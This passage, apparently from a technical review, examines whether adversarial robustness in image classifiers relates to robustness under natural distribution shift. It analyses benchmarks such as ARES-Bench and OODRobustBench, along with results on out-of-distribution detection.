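Taori and colleagues also checked whether the models that gain most on synthetic tests gain most on natural ones. They excluded the standard models and correlated effective robustness under attack with effective robustness on each natural shift. For the average over four PGD attacks, the correlation was −0.04 on ImageNet-V2 and −0.19 on ObjectNet, but 0.84 and 0.70 on the two video consistency tests. Results were similar for the two norms, with correlations on the same four tests of −0.05, −0.22, 0.71 and 0.63 for an l2 attack of size 0.5, and 0.01, −0.18, 0.76 and 0.69 for an l-infinity attack of size 2/255.

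The correlations are high where the natural test resembles an attack. The consistency test uses the worst of several nearly identical neighbouring video frames, much as an attacker looks for the worst small change. A photograph of a different chair from an odd angle is far from every training image in both norms, so there is no obvious reason for resistance to small changes to help.

Robustness to corruptions was little better at predicting robustness to natural shifts. Average effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of 0.25 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 and 0.06 with effective robustness on ObjectNet. One reason is that networks tend to learn the particular change they see in training. When Taori and colleagues altered the colour saturation of test images, a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered saturation lost 1 point of accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-50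 lost 12. Across video frames, they lost 18 and 19 points respectively.

Some earlier work found much stronger links. Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour corruptions and robustness on video. Taori and colleagues found corresponding correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.5 in their collection. They suspect that clean accuracy produced much of the earlier correlation, though the two studies also prepared their videos differently.

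### More training data

Training on much more data was the main exception. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram images have an effective robustness of about +1.5 points on ImageNet-V2, and their clean accuracy stays high, so their accuracy on the new images rises too. But the gains from extra data are small and inconsistent. In the best case, it reduced the drop between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images has an effective robustness of −0.23.

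Adding more images of the same kind seems to move a model along the line without lifting it above. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet, the networks lost accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 but stayed on the line. Training on fewer classes had the same result. Lifting a model above the line apparently takes images of a different kind, which would also explain the contrast with adversarial training, since that adds only variations very close to the training images. Taori and colleagues mention the diversity and quality of labels as possible causes, and also that extra data may help only once a model is already very accurate. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

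*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers 36 newer models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data lowered the failure rate by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far larger but less selective collections. Despite the paper's title, these figures are evidence about distribution shift, because the tests used random perturbations, masks, altered objects, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and did not include worst-case l2 or l-infinity attacks.

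Extra data can improve performance under shift without making a model adversarially robust. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, with standard networks of the same design. On five datasets of renditions, sketches, stylized images, edges and silhouettes, the standard networks kept 56% of their clean accuracy and the vision-language models kept all of it. Under adversarial attack, the standard networks kept 18% and the vision-language models 10%. The vision-language models' web training images probably include many drawings and sketches, which may explain some of their advantage under shift, but these models also beat others trained on similarly large datasets.

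Ordinary pre-training does not reliably help adversarial training either. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained Swin-B, a transformer that processes an image at several scales. Its robust accuracy was 57.3% when training started from random weights and 57.4% when it started from weights learned on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of 14 million images. A vision transformer that started from the image encoder of CLIP, a vision-language model, reached 42.8%, compared with 49.7% from random weights.

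### The trade-off within one architecture

The models in Taori and colleagues' collection are mostly convolutional networks from before 2020. ARES-Bench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, also includes transformers and ConvNeXts. Its 55 models differ in architecture and training method, which may be standard training, pre-training, self-supervised learning or adversarial training. Liu and colleagues did their own adversarial training against l-infinity attacks of size 4/255, so the comparisons below concern that norm.

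ARES-Bench uses robustness curves instead of a single robust accuracy. For each of 1,000 images, a binary search finds the smallest attack budget at which the model fails, and the curve shows the share of images the model still classifies correctly at each budget. The ranking of models can change with the budget. A ResNet-152 that other researchers trained at 16/255 has 41.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 46.7% for Liu and colleagues' own ResNet-152, but it is the more robust of the two at 8/255. It is also less accurate on ImageNet-V2, at 49.0% compared with 60.0%. The more robust of these two networks is therefore also the more accurate on ImageNet-V2 when robustness is measured at 4/255, but the less accurate when it is measured at 8/255.

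The table gives accuracy before and after adversarial training for five of the architectures, in percent.

| Architecture | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | Robust accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 → 66.1 | 63.3 → 53.0 | 17.9 → 9.1 | 35.4 → 40.3 | 34.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2 → 72.4 | 66.9 → 60.0 | 20.0 → 13.0 | 40.5 → 47.2 | 46.7 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 → 73.4 | 61.6 → 60.4 | 13.2 → 12.7 | 32.8 → 50.7 | 49.7 |
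| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 → 77.1 | 73.7 → 64.9 | 26.3 → 16.5 | 51.3 → 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 → 76.8 | 72.3 → 64.5 | 25.5 → 15.5 | 46.6 → 53.5 | 57.3 |

Liu and colleagues adversarially trained eleven architectures for which ARES-Bench also has a standard version. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet for all eleven. It also lowered the ImageNet-C score for ten, so RobustBench's one l-infinity model is not unusual in doing poorly on that benchmark. Ten of the eleven improved on ImageNet-R.

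Liu and colleagues attribute this pattern to adversarially trained networks relying more on an object's shape and less on its texture. This helps when an artist changes the texture, but not when the camera moves or the object is unusual. Hesse and colleagues measured the same tendency using images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. In eleven matched pairs of networks, adversarial training raised the share of decisions based on shape from 29% to 72%.

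ViT-B, a plain vision transformer, is a partial exception to the trade-off, because its average accuracy over all ten of ARES-Bench's datasets rose from 35.8% to 39.1%. The gain comes mostly from ImageNet-R, sketches and stylized images. Liu and colleagues suspect that attacked images act as extra training data for an architecture with few built-in assumptions about images. ViT-B also had more room to improve, because a standard ViT-B trained on ImageNet alone scores well below a ConvNeXt of similar size.

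### How the trend can reverse across architectures

The relation reverses when only adversarially trained models are compared. Across the twelve that Liu and colleagues trained, from ResNet-50 to Swin-L, accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet rises with robust accuracy, which accounts for 98% of the variation in ImageNet-V2 accuracy and 96% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy. Swin-L's robust accuracy is 28 points higher than ResNet-50's, and its ImageNet-V2 accuracy is 14 points higher.

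There is no contradiction between this and the trade-off. Suppose there are three architectures, A, B and C, and someone trains each of them once against a weak attack and once against a strong one:

| Imaginary model | Robust accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| A, weak attack | 30% | 55% |
| A, strong attack | 40% | 52% |
| B, weak attack | 45% | 61% |
| B, strong attack | 55% | 58% |
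| C, weak attack | 60% | 67% |
| C, strong attack | 70% | 64% |

Within every architecture, accuracy under shift falls by three points for every ten points of robust accuracy gained. Across all six models, however, the correlation is +0.77, and the fitted line rises three points under shift for every ten points of robust accuracy. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, occurs because C is better than A at both tasks and the differences between architectures outweigh the trade-off within each one. The pooled trend could help someone choose between finished models, but training C against a still stronger attack would not improve its accuracy under shift.

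Standard models have almost no robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but in the same eleven architectures as before, they average 68.6% on ImageNet-V2, against 60.7% for the versions that Liu and colleagues adversarially trained. A line through both groups therefore slopes downwards, and the sign of the correlation between robust accuracy and ImageNet-V2 accuracy depends on whether the collection includes standard models.

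Clean accuracy remains the simplest explanation for the upward trend among the robust models. It accounts for 99.7% of the variation in their ImageNet-V2 accuracy, which leaves almost none for robustness to explain. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L with 78.1% clean accuracy gets 66.2% on ImageNet-V2, and a standard ResNet-152 with 78.2% clean accuracy gets 66.9%. On ImageNet-R, however, the ConvNeXt-L gets 59.4% and the ResNet-152 gets 40.5%, so clean accuracy does not fully explain accuracy on every shift.

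### A pool of 326 models

Hesse and colleagues provide the broadest recent test, with 326 ImageNet models. They measure adversarial robustness as the share of clean accuracy a model keeps under two gradient attacks, a single-step attack and PGD. They measure corruption robustness as the share it keeps on ImageNet-C, and robustness to style changes as the share it keeps on the five datasets of renditions, sketches and similar images. Across all the models, adversarial robustness had no significant rank correlation with corruption robustness (p = 0.84) or robustness to style changes (p = 0.15). When they included only models like those in ARES-Bench, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.69.

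Hesse and colleagues present this as a reproduction of a later version of ARES-Bench, which they say reports a positive correlation "for a given architecture". The 2023 text instead reports a trade-off within a given architecture. The restricted pool used by Hesse and colleagues mixes many architectures, so it supports a correlation across architectures but is not evidence against the trade-off within each one.

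The null result for the full pool is less informative than the pool's size suggests, because few of the 326 models are strongly robust. On average, they keep 20% of their accuracy under the two gradient attacks but only 4% under AutoAttack, a stronger test that nearly all of them fail. Some models look robust only because the gradient attacks are weaker. For instance, networks trained with a long modern recipe called A1 kept 47% of their accuracy under the gradient attacks but only 5% under AutoAttack, and they did very badly on corruptions. Hesse and colleagues found that switching to AutoAttack left their significant conclusions unchanged, but the AutoAttack ranking mostly compares models with hardly any robustness.

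Their eleven matched pairs, which include adversarially trained ConvNeXts, vision transformers and a Swin-B, are more useful here. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 82% to 74% and raised the share of it kept under attack from 12% to 52%. The share kept fell from 66% to 62% on corrupted images and rose from 60% to 63% under changes of style. Neither difference is statistically significant, although the paper lists better robustness to changes of style among the benefits of adversarial training. Because clean accuracy fell, the models probably labelled fewer of the shifted images correctly after adversarial training, even where the share rose.

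### Segmentation, detection and language

Similar studies now exist for tasks other than classification. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers 76 segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, and 61 object detectors, which draw boxes around objects. For each model, it compares the worst result under several attacks with the worst result over a range of corruptions.

In segmentation, l-infinity attacks of size 8/255 made almost every model fail, so robustness varied too little to correlate with anything. Under l2 attacks, robustness rose with performance on corrupted images. The paper describes this correlation as positive but not strong in the main text, and as strong in the summary table. Clean performance also rose with l2 robustness, so it may explain this correlation too.

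In detection, performance on corrupted images correlated strongly with clean performance but showed no correlation with l-infinity robustness. The missing correlation may be partly due to scoring each model on its worst corruption. The detectors failed almost completely on a few corruptions, such as simulated motion blur and fog, so this method pushed every model's score towards zero.

*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) found that robustness to altered prompts and accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text were unrelated in Llama2-7b, negatively related in Llama2-13b and positively related in Mixtral-8x7b. The experiment was small, with three or four prompting methods per model and two benchmarks for each measure, and a single benchmark strongly influenced the negative result.

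## Whether adversarial robustness itself survives distribution shift

Distribution shift and an attack can occur together, as when someone adversarially perturbs a foggy photograph. Robust accuracy under shift is the share of shifted images that a model classifies correctly despite every attack tried within the usual perturbation budget. High clean accuracy under shift doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy, because small perturbations may easily change the model's correct predictions.

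Croce and colleagues measured the adversarial robustness of the RobustBench models under distribution shift by running AutoAttack on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, with the same norm and perturbation budget as on CIFAR-10. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher robust accuracy on the three variants, for both l-infinity and l2. They conclude that robustness is maintained under shift, but the correlation only shows that the models' ranking stays roughly the same, which could happen even if every model lost half its robustness.

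### The OODRobustBench collection

Li and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale with their benchmark, OODRobustBench. Of its 706 models, 396 used l-infinity training on CIFAR-10 (at 8/255), 239 used l2 training on CIFAR-10 (at 0.5) and 56 used l-infinity training on ImageNet (at 4/255). The other 15 are CIFAR-10 models built to resist corruptions or attacks outside both norms. RobustBench and other published work supplied 187 of the 706 models. Li and colleagues trained the rest on CIFAR-10, mostly by combining 20 convolutional architectures with four adversarial training methods. Some of these were much weaker than the published models, so they removed those whose clean and robust accuracies, in percent, added up to less than 110, which left 557 models.

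The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts, but each model is tested on only 19 of them: 15 standard corruptions and the four natural shifts for its dataset. For ImageNet models, the natural shifts are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. For CIFAR-10 models, they are the re-collections CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, the ImageNet part of CINIC-10, and CIFAR10-R. Li and colleagues made CIFAR10-R by shrinking images from ImageNet-R, which covers eight of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The overall score is the mean of the natural-shift average and the corruption average, so each natural shift counts almost four times as much as each corruption.

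Each corruption comes in five strengths, so testing one model takes 80 rounds of attacks. AutoAttack would have been too slow, so Li and colleagues used MM5, a minimum-margin attack that is about 32 times faster. On the original test images, the two attacks gave robust accuracies for the public RobustBench models that differed by 0.16 percentage points on average. On corrupted images, the gap was never larger than 0.4 points for the ten models they compared. MM5 was slightly too weak for two of the public models, so they tested those with a stronger version.

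### The size of the drop

Robust accuracy fell substantially in all three large groups. The table gives the average drops in percentage points. Threat shift keeps the original images but applies an attack that was not used in training.

| Training | Drop under dataset shift | Drop under threat shift |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 27 | 22 |

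Some dataset shifts reduced robust accuracy far more than average. For the CIFAR-10 l-infinity models, it fell by 38 points on CIFAR10-R, 32 under reduced contrast and 30 in fog.

Part of the loss in robust accuracy comes from images that the model gets wrong even without an attack. Under dataset shift, the most robust CIFAR-10 l-infinity model in the benchmark, a WideResNet-70-16, drops from 93.2% to 76.0% clean accuracy and from 70.7% to 44.4% robust accuracy. Attacks fail on 76% of the images it classifies correctly in the original test set, but on only 58% of those it classifies correctly after the shift. Had this share stayed at 76%, robust accuracy would have fallen to about 58% instead of 44%. So roughly half of the 26-point drop comes from ordinary mistakes on shifted images, and the other half from correct answers that are easier to overturn.

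On ImageNet, mistakes on clean images account for more of the loss. The most robust model there, a Swin-L, loses 36 points of robust accuracy, and by the same calculation, about 25 of those points come from the fall in clean accuracy.

### Straight-line fits and their exceptions

For most dataset shifts, robust accuracy on the shifted images is close to a linear function of robust accuracy on the original ones, with an R-squared above 0.9. The same is true of clean accuracy on the two sets of images. Li and colleagues call a model's distance from the robustness line its adversarial effective robustness. It adapts Taori and colleagues' measure by replacing clean accuracy with robust accuracy:

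adversarial effective robustness = robust accuracy under shift − β(robust accuracy on the original images),

where β is the fitted line. From the values they give for individual models, one can recover the line for CIFAR-10 l-infinity models, averaged over all dataset shifts. It is about 0.713 × robust accuracy − 5.2. A model with 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 should therefore have about 37.6% under shift, and one that reaches 39% has an adversarial effective robustness of +1.4 points.

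The OODRobustBench developers argue in their website's FAQ that the linear trend is surprising because accuracy and robustness usually trade off against each other. This trade-off doesn't seem very relevant, though, because it is between clean and robust accuracy, whereas the trend compares robust accuracy on two sets of images under the same attack. A strong correlation is unsurprising for sets as similar as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. It is more informative that the trend also holds for most of the corruptions.

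The fits are looser for CIFAR10-R, ImageNet-A, noise, fog and contrast. On CIFAR-10, they loosen further when Li and colleagues remove the weaker models. Removing those models narrows the range of robust accuracies, which by itself tends to lower R-squared, but R-squared falls less for the other shifts, so the models that depart from the line must be mostly the strong, published ones. This limits the practical value of the trend, since those are the models people would consider using.

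The largest exception is a WideResNet-28-10 trained with HAT, a method meant to reduce the clean accuracy lost in gaining robustness. Its robust accuracy is 60.9% on CIFAR-10 but falls by 46 points under Gaussian noise, 43 under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise, compared with average falls of 9, 12 and 8 points. It ranks 22nd overall on the original images and 57th under shift. Its clean accuracy under dataset shift is 69.4%, about normal for a model of its kind, and does not indicate the loss of robustness.

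The HAT method is probably not the cause, because three other public HAT networks don't have this problem. Milder collapses under noise also occur in models trained with the augmentation methods AutoAugment and IDBH, and in vision transformers trained with one particular recipe. Li and colleagues suspect an image transformation that the two augmentation methods share, but they have not identified the cause. Until the cause is known, the only safe way to check a model for this weakness is to attack it on noisy images.

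Where the linear trend holds, using it may not require labels. Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of l-infinity models gave the same answer on attacked images. Agreement on CIFAR-10 predicted agreement on CIFAR-10.1 (R-squared 0.99) and under impulse noise (R-squared 0.95). An existing method uses this kind of pattern to estimate accuracy on unlabelled images, and these results suggest that it would also work for robust accuracy.

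### A fixed budget on different images

Fog and reduced contrast may be exceptions partly because they narrow the range of pixel values while the attack budget stays fixed at 8/255 per value. If an image's contrast falls to 40% of its original level, a change of 8/255 is as large relative to the remaining contrast as a change of 20/255 was to the original.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, give an example of how much the distribution of the images can matter. Suppose the images are uniformly distributed over lists of d values between 0 and 1, and the class depends on whether the first value is above 1/2. An l-infinity attacker with budget ε can only change the class of images whose first value is within ε of 1/2, which make up a fraction 2ε of all images. If the class depends instead on whether the sum of the values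 is above d/2, the attacker can move this sum by dε, but its typical distance from d/2 grows only with the square root of d. The attack therefore succeeds on at least a fraction 1 − 1/(4dε²) of the images.

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and an ε of 8/255, these fractions are about 6% and at least 91%. Each task has a classifier with perfect clean accuracy, and an invertible transformation of the images turns one task into the other. Such a transformation can leave the best possible clean accuracy unchanged while almost eliminating the robust accuracy of the best clean classifier.

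Real images show a milder version of this effect. When Ding and colleagues pulled the pixel values of CIFAR-10 towards mid-grey, robust accuracy fell from 43.2% to 33.0%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. When they pushed the values towards 0 and 1 instead, robust accuracy rose to 79.7%, and the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. They trained a new network on each altered version and tested it on images altered in the same way, so unfamiliar test images can't explain the differences.

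If the same is true of fog, some of the drop in OODRobustBench is not a failure to generalise, because even a network trained on foggy images might not regain its former robust accuracy at the same budget. But the relative size of the budget is probably not the full explanation. When Ding and colleagues rescaled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset to match the average distances between classes, the trained networks still differed in robustness.

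### Do more robust models lose more?

Li and colleagues report that models that are more robust on the original images lose more robustness under shift, which they interpret as diminishing returns. The table compares a very robust model with a less robust one in each group.

| Model | Robust accuracy | Under dataset shift (share kept) | Under threat shift (share kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 l-infinity, WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7% | 44.4% (63%) | 35.8% (51%) |
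| CIFAR-10 l-infinity, ResNet-18 variant | 43.3% | 25.3% (58%) | 24.8% (57%) |
| CIFAR-10 l2, WideResNet-70-16 | 85.0% | 60.8% (72%) | 36.7% (43%) |
| CIFAR-10 l2, ResNet-50 | 69.3% | 46.7% (67%) | 17.7% (26%) |
| ImageNet l-infinity, Swin-L | 59.8% | 23.6% (39%) | 29.9% (50%) |
| ImageNet l-infinity, ResNet-50 | 32.0% | 9.2% (29%) | 13.7% (43%) |

The claim is right for dataset shift if the loss of robustness is measured in points. The first model loses 26.3 points and the second loses 18.0. But the first model starts out more robust, and it keeps a slightly larger share of its robustness. The same holds for the l2 and ImageNet pairs.

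The fitted line explains both patterns. As robust accuracy rises, the loss in points grows because the slope is below 1, and the share of robust accuracy kept under shift grows because the intercept is negative. Each extra point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 goes with about 0.7 more points under shift, whether a model starts from 45% or 65%.

Results under threat shift support the claim more, at least for CIFAR-10 l-infinity models. The line for these models is roughly 0.467 × robust accuracy + 4.8. Because its intercept is positive, the share of robust accuracy kept under the shift falls as models become more robust. The other two groups do not follow this pattern in the table.

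### Robust accuracy as a predictor of clean accuracy under shift

The fits described so far compare the same measure, either clean or robust accuracy, on the original and shifted images. Li and colleagues also compared each measure on the original images with the other measure under shift. On CIFAR-10, they found no correlation between robust accuracy on the original images and clean accuracy under shift, or between clean accuracy on the original images and robust accuracy under shift. On ImageNet, both correlations were weak.

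This seems to contradict Croce and colleagues, who found that clean accuracy under shift rises with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the two teams tested different collections of models. In RobustBench, models with higher robust accuracy also tend to have higher clean accuracy, largely because their developers used more data and computation. Many of the CIFAR-10 models that Li and colleagues trained themselves have high clean accuracy but poor robustness, which breaks the correlation. Most of their ImageNet models are published ones, which would explain why some correlation remains there.

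Li and colleagues do not name the training recipes responsible, but TRADES is a likely one. It adds a weighted penalty to the ordinary loss when an attack changes the network's output. Li and colleagues used weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, which are low enough to favour clean accuracy.

The disagreement is evidence about the cause of RobustBench's trend. If robustness itself helped models classify unattacked images under shift, some correlation should remain in a collection of models where robust and clean accuracy are no longer linked. On CIFAR-10 the correlation vanished, as we would expect if robust accuracy was only a proxy for clean accuracy.

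In their FAQ, the OODRobustBench developers instead criticise RobustBench's analysis for covering only three shifts and 39 models from two related architecture families. This limited size is probably not the main issue, because Li and colleagues themselves report that variety among convolutional architectures affected the correlations less than variety in training methods did.

### Attacks that training did not include

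The l-infinity and l2 norms belong to a family called the l_p norms. The threat-shift tests use two attacks from this family and four from outside it:

- An attack in the training norm with a larger budget. It is 12/255 for CIFAR-10 l-infinity models, 1 for l2 models and 8/255 for ImageNet models.
- An attack in the other norm. CIFAR-10 l-infinity models face an l2 attack of 0.5, l2 models face an l-infinity attack of 8/255, and ImageNet models face an l2 attack of 1.
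- PPGD, which works like PGD but limits how different the image looks, as estimated from the internal activations of a neural network.
- LPA, which uses the same estimate of visual difference but penalises large changes instead of projecting the image back into a permitted region.
- ReColor, which remaps the colours of the image, so that pixels of the same colour change in the same way.
- StAdv, which moves pixels by small distances and so bends the image slightly.

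Robust accuracy against the training attack predicts robust accuracy against other l_p attacks, whether they use a larger budget or the other norm, with an R-squared above 0.7 in all three groups. The fit is tighter for a larger budget in the same norm than for a change of norm. Outside the l_p family, robust accuracy against the training attack correlates well only with robust accuracy against ReColor. The correlation is poor for PPGD, LPA and StAdv, and for LPA and StAdv the R-squared is close to 0 among the CIFAR-10 l-infinity models.

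One possible reason is that ReColor changes each pixel's colour by a limited amount, much as an l-infinity attack does, while StAdv can change some pixels much more. If StAdv shifts the edge between a black and a white region by a fraction of a pixel, the values along that edge change by far more than 8/255. A network can learn to ignore small changes across the whole image and still have no defence against these larger ones.

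The drops of 18 and 42 points don't show whether l-infinity or l2 training transfers better to other attacks, because Li and colleagues gave the l2 models, which dropped 42 points, harder tests. The larger budget for attacks on the l2 models was twice the training budget, compared with one and a half times for the CIFAR-10 l-infinity models. The l-infinity test of the l2 models also allowed changes about three and a half times as large in l2 norm as those in training.

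A high correlation between norms is also compatible with large differences in level. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, start from the fact that a network trained for one l_p norm remains vulnerable to attacks in others. They took a CIFAR-10 network with l-infinity training and continued to train it against l2 attacks for ten passes through the data, after an original 200. They then mixed the weights of the two networks:

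mixed weights = w × (l-infinity weights) + (1 − w) × (weights after l2 training).

Changing w moves the mixture gradually from one kind of robustness to the other, with no further training. The trade-off between l-infinity and l2 robustness is mild, and some mixtures beat both of their component networks. The best l-infinity robustness on CIFAR-10 came at a w of 0.9, so adding a little of the l2 network helped against l-infinity attacks. With the l1 norm, which limits the sum of all the changes and so permits large changes to a few pixels, moving towards one kind of robustness steadily reduced the other. Networks trained against similar norms seem to learn similar features, which fits the strong correlation between l2 and l-infinity robustness in OODRobustBench.

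Training against a visual-similarity attack gives a very different pattern of robustness. In Li and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-18 with ordinary l-infinity training had 49.4% robust accuracy against its training attack but averaged 19.1% against the four attacks outside the l_p family. For a ResNet-50 trained with a visual-similarity attack, the corresponding figures were 28.6% and 48.4%. The comparison favors the second network because two of the four test attacks closely resemble the one it trained on.

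### Methods above the line

Most ways of improving robustness move a model along the line that relates robust accuracy on the original distribution to robust accuracy under shift, without raising it far above that line. For a WideResNet-70-16 trained with one recipe, adding generated training images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.2% to 66.2% and robust accuracy under dataset shift from 35.9% to 42.8%. The line predicts 6.4 points of that 6.9-point gain under shift. Adding real images had almost the same effect.

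Architecture matters somewhat more. Among ImageNet models trained with the same recipe, a ViT-B has an adversarial effective robustness of +1.5 points under dataset shift, and a ResNet-152 has −1.3. A ConvNeXt-B has only +0.3, but its robust accuracy under shift is higher than the ViT-B's (21.7% against 18.0%) because it is much more robust before the shift. As with Taori and colleagues' measure, a model can have a high score and still have low accuracy.

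Deviations from the line are larger under threat shift. Hypersphere embedding (HE) makes a network's class scores depend on the angles between its internal features and the class weights. For an HE model with 53.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the line predicts about 30% under threat shift. The model gets 46.2%, which is 16.2 points above the prediction, and moves from 70th to third place in the overall ranking. MMA, which trains on perturbations sized for each image, is 10.7 points above the line. Adaptive smoothing, which mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one, is 9.4 points above it.

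None of the three gains under dataset shift, where their values are −0.7, 0.0 and −1.0, so whatever protects them from unfamiliar attacks does not also help with unfamiliar images. The gains under threat shift may also be overstated, because an attack only gives an upper bound on robustness. Li and colleagues' comparison with AutoAttack covers MM5, not the four attacks outside the l_p family, and MMA is one of the two models for which MM5 proved slightly too weak. Attacks tailored to these models would help test whether the gains are real.

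Variation regularization discourages a network from representing different perturbations of the same image differently. It is above the line on both kinds of shift, by 1.5 points for dataset shift and 6.6 for threat shift, but its clean accuracy is 72.7%, about 14 points below a comparison model with ordinary adversarial training. A method that combined several attacks with a technique for distribution shift had 26.2% robust accuracy under dataset shift, compared with 30.2% for ordinary adversarial training.

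### The extrapolated ceilings

Li and colleagues also use the fitted lines to estimate how far current methods could go. They ask what robust accuracy under shift a model would have if its robust accuracy on the original images were perfect:

ceiling = slope × 100 + intercept.

For CIFAR-10 l-infinity models under dataset shift, this ceiling is 0.713 × 100 − 5.2, or about 66%. It is 71% for CIFAR-10 l2 models and 43% for ImageNet l-infinity models. Under threat shift, the ceilings are 52%, 35% and 52%, in the same order. Li and colleagues conclude that improving l_p robustness with existing methods is unlikely to produce models that are highly robust under shift.

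These numbers are fragile as forecasts. The most robust ImageNet model in the benchmark has 59.8% robust accuracy, so the ImageNet ceiling extends the line 40 points beyond the data. The l2 ceiling of 35% under threat shift is too low, because the best l2 model already gets 36.7% with a robust accuracy of only 85% on the original images. The l2 models that Li and colleagues trained follow a different trend from the published ones, and a single line through both groups describes neither very well.

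Whether there is a ceiling below 100% also depends on the scale. Taori and colleagues fitted their lines to log(a / (1 − a)) rather than to the accuracy a. On that scale, any rising line maps perfect accuracy on the original images to perfect accuracy under shift, so there is no ceiling. It is hard to tell from the available data which approach fits better. A curve fitted their way that meets the CIFAR-10 l-infinity line at robust accuracies of 40% and 70% stays within about a percentage point of it in between. At 90%, however, the curve predicts 70% under shift and the straight line predicts 59%.

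Neither extrapolation is very reliable, but the slopes are well supported within the range of existing models, and they are discouraging. A 10-point gain in robust accuracy on ImageNet is associated with a gain of about 5 points under dataset shift on average, and only about 1 point in fog. Ding and colleagues' results also suggest that some shifts limit robustness regardless of the training method, because the images themselves allow less robustness at a fixed perturbation budget.

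### Later work

Attacking shifted images has not become standard practice. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training and testing robust vision models, runs AutoAttack on the standard test set and separately measures accuracy under distribution shift on seven variants of ImageNet. This protocol would miss the HAT model's collapse under attack on shifted images, because its robust accuracy on ordinary images and its clean accuracy on shifted ones both look normal.

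In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer a real shift for models trained on web-scale data, which already contains many blurred and heavily compressed pictures. A high score may then only mean that a model has seen similar images before. The paper proposes six new distortions that are rare even in such data. This objection to OODRobustBench's corruption shifts has little force for most of the benchmark's models, which were trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but it would matter if the benchmark included adversarially trained vision-language models.

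## Out-of-distribution detection across the RobustBench models

Croce and colleagues also tested how well the CIFAR-10 networks in the Model Zoo detect images of unknown classes. They used each network's maximum softmax probability as the detection score and measured AUROC with CIFAR-100, SVHN and Textures as the unknown images.

Most l-infinity models were worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs than the standard model. Extra training data can improve detection in standard training, but it did not similarly improve detection in these models. The l2 models were about as good as the standard model, and one, by Augustin and colleagues, was better.

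### How large the l-infinity deficit is

Croce and colleagues plot the AUROC values without listing them, but later work gives figures for similar networks. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, used the same score on two CIFAR-10 classifiers. With CIFAR-100 as the unknown images, the AUROC was 0.879 for the standard classifier and 0.793 for the adversarially trained one, so the chance that a CIFAR-100 image gets a higher confidence than a CIFAR-10 image was about 12% for the first and 21% for the second. With SVHN, the AUROCs were 0.918 and 0.851. *RODEO* (2025) gives a similar figure, 0.805, for an adversarially trained model on CIFAR-100.

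The RobustBench test followed up an earlier observation. In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training against l-infinity attacks of 8/255. They set each detector's threshold so that 95% of CIFAR-10 images passed as known, then counted how many unknown images also passed. ODIN, one of the detectors, refines maximum softmax probability by rescaling the network's scores and slightly altering each image to raise the network's confidence. With ODIN, adversarial training raised the share of unknown images that passed from 18% to 65% on VOC12, a collection of ordinary photographs, from 25% to 73% on ImageNet photographs, and from 13% to 99.9% on Gaussian noise.

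These increases look larger than the changes in AUROC partly because the measure is harsher. The least confident 5% of known images determine the threshold, so a network that is very unsure about a few of them will accept many unknown images. AUROC, by contrast, averages over all thresholds. Both measures still show the same problem, which is unlikely to be peculiar to one network because RobustBench includes dozens of models.

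### Whether l2 models really match standard ones

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) list exact values for l2 models in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*. One is the public model with 90.83% clean accuracy, which is also in RobustBench. The others are ResNet-50s they trained, including two with their own method, RATIO. The table shows their results beside the l-infinity comparison.

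| CIFAR-10 model | Reported by | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Augustin and colleagues | 0.916 | 0.968 |
| l2, attack size 0.25 | Augustin and colleagues | 0.891 | 0.953 |
| l2, attack size 0.5 | Augustin and colleagues | 0.853 | 0.935 |
| Public l2 model, attack size 0.5 | Augustin and colleagues | 0.843 | 0.919 |
| RATIO, attack size 0.25 | Augustin and colleagues | 0.916 | 0.964 |
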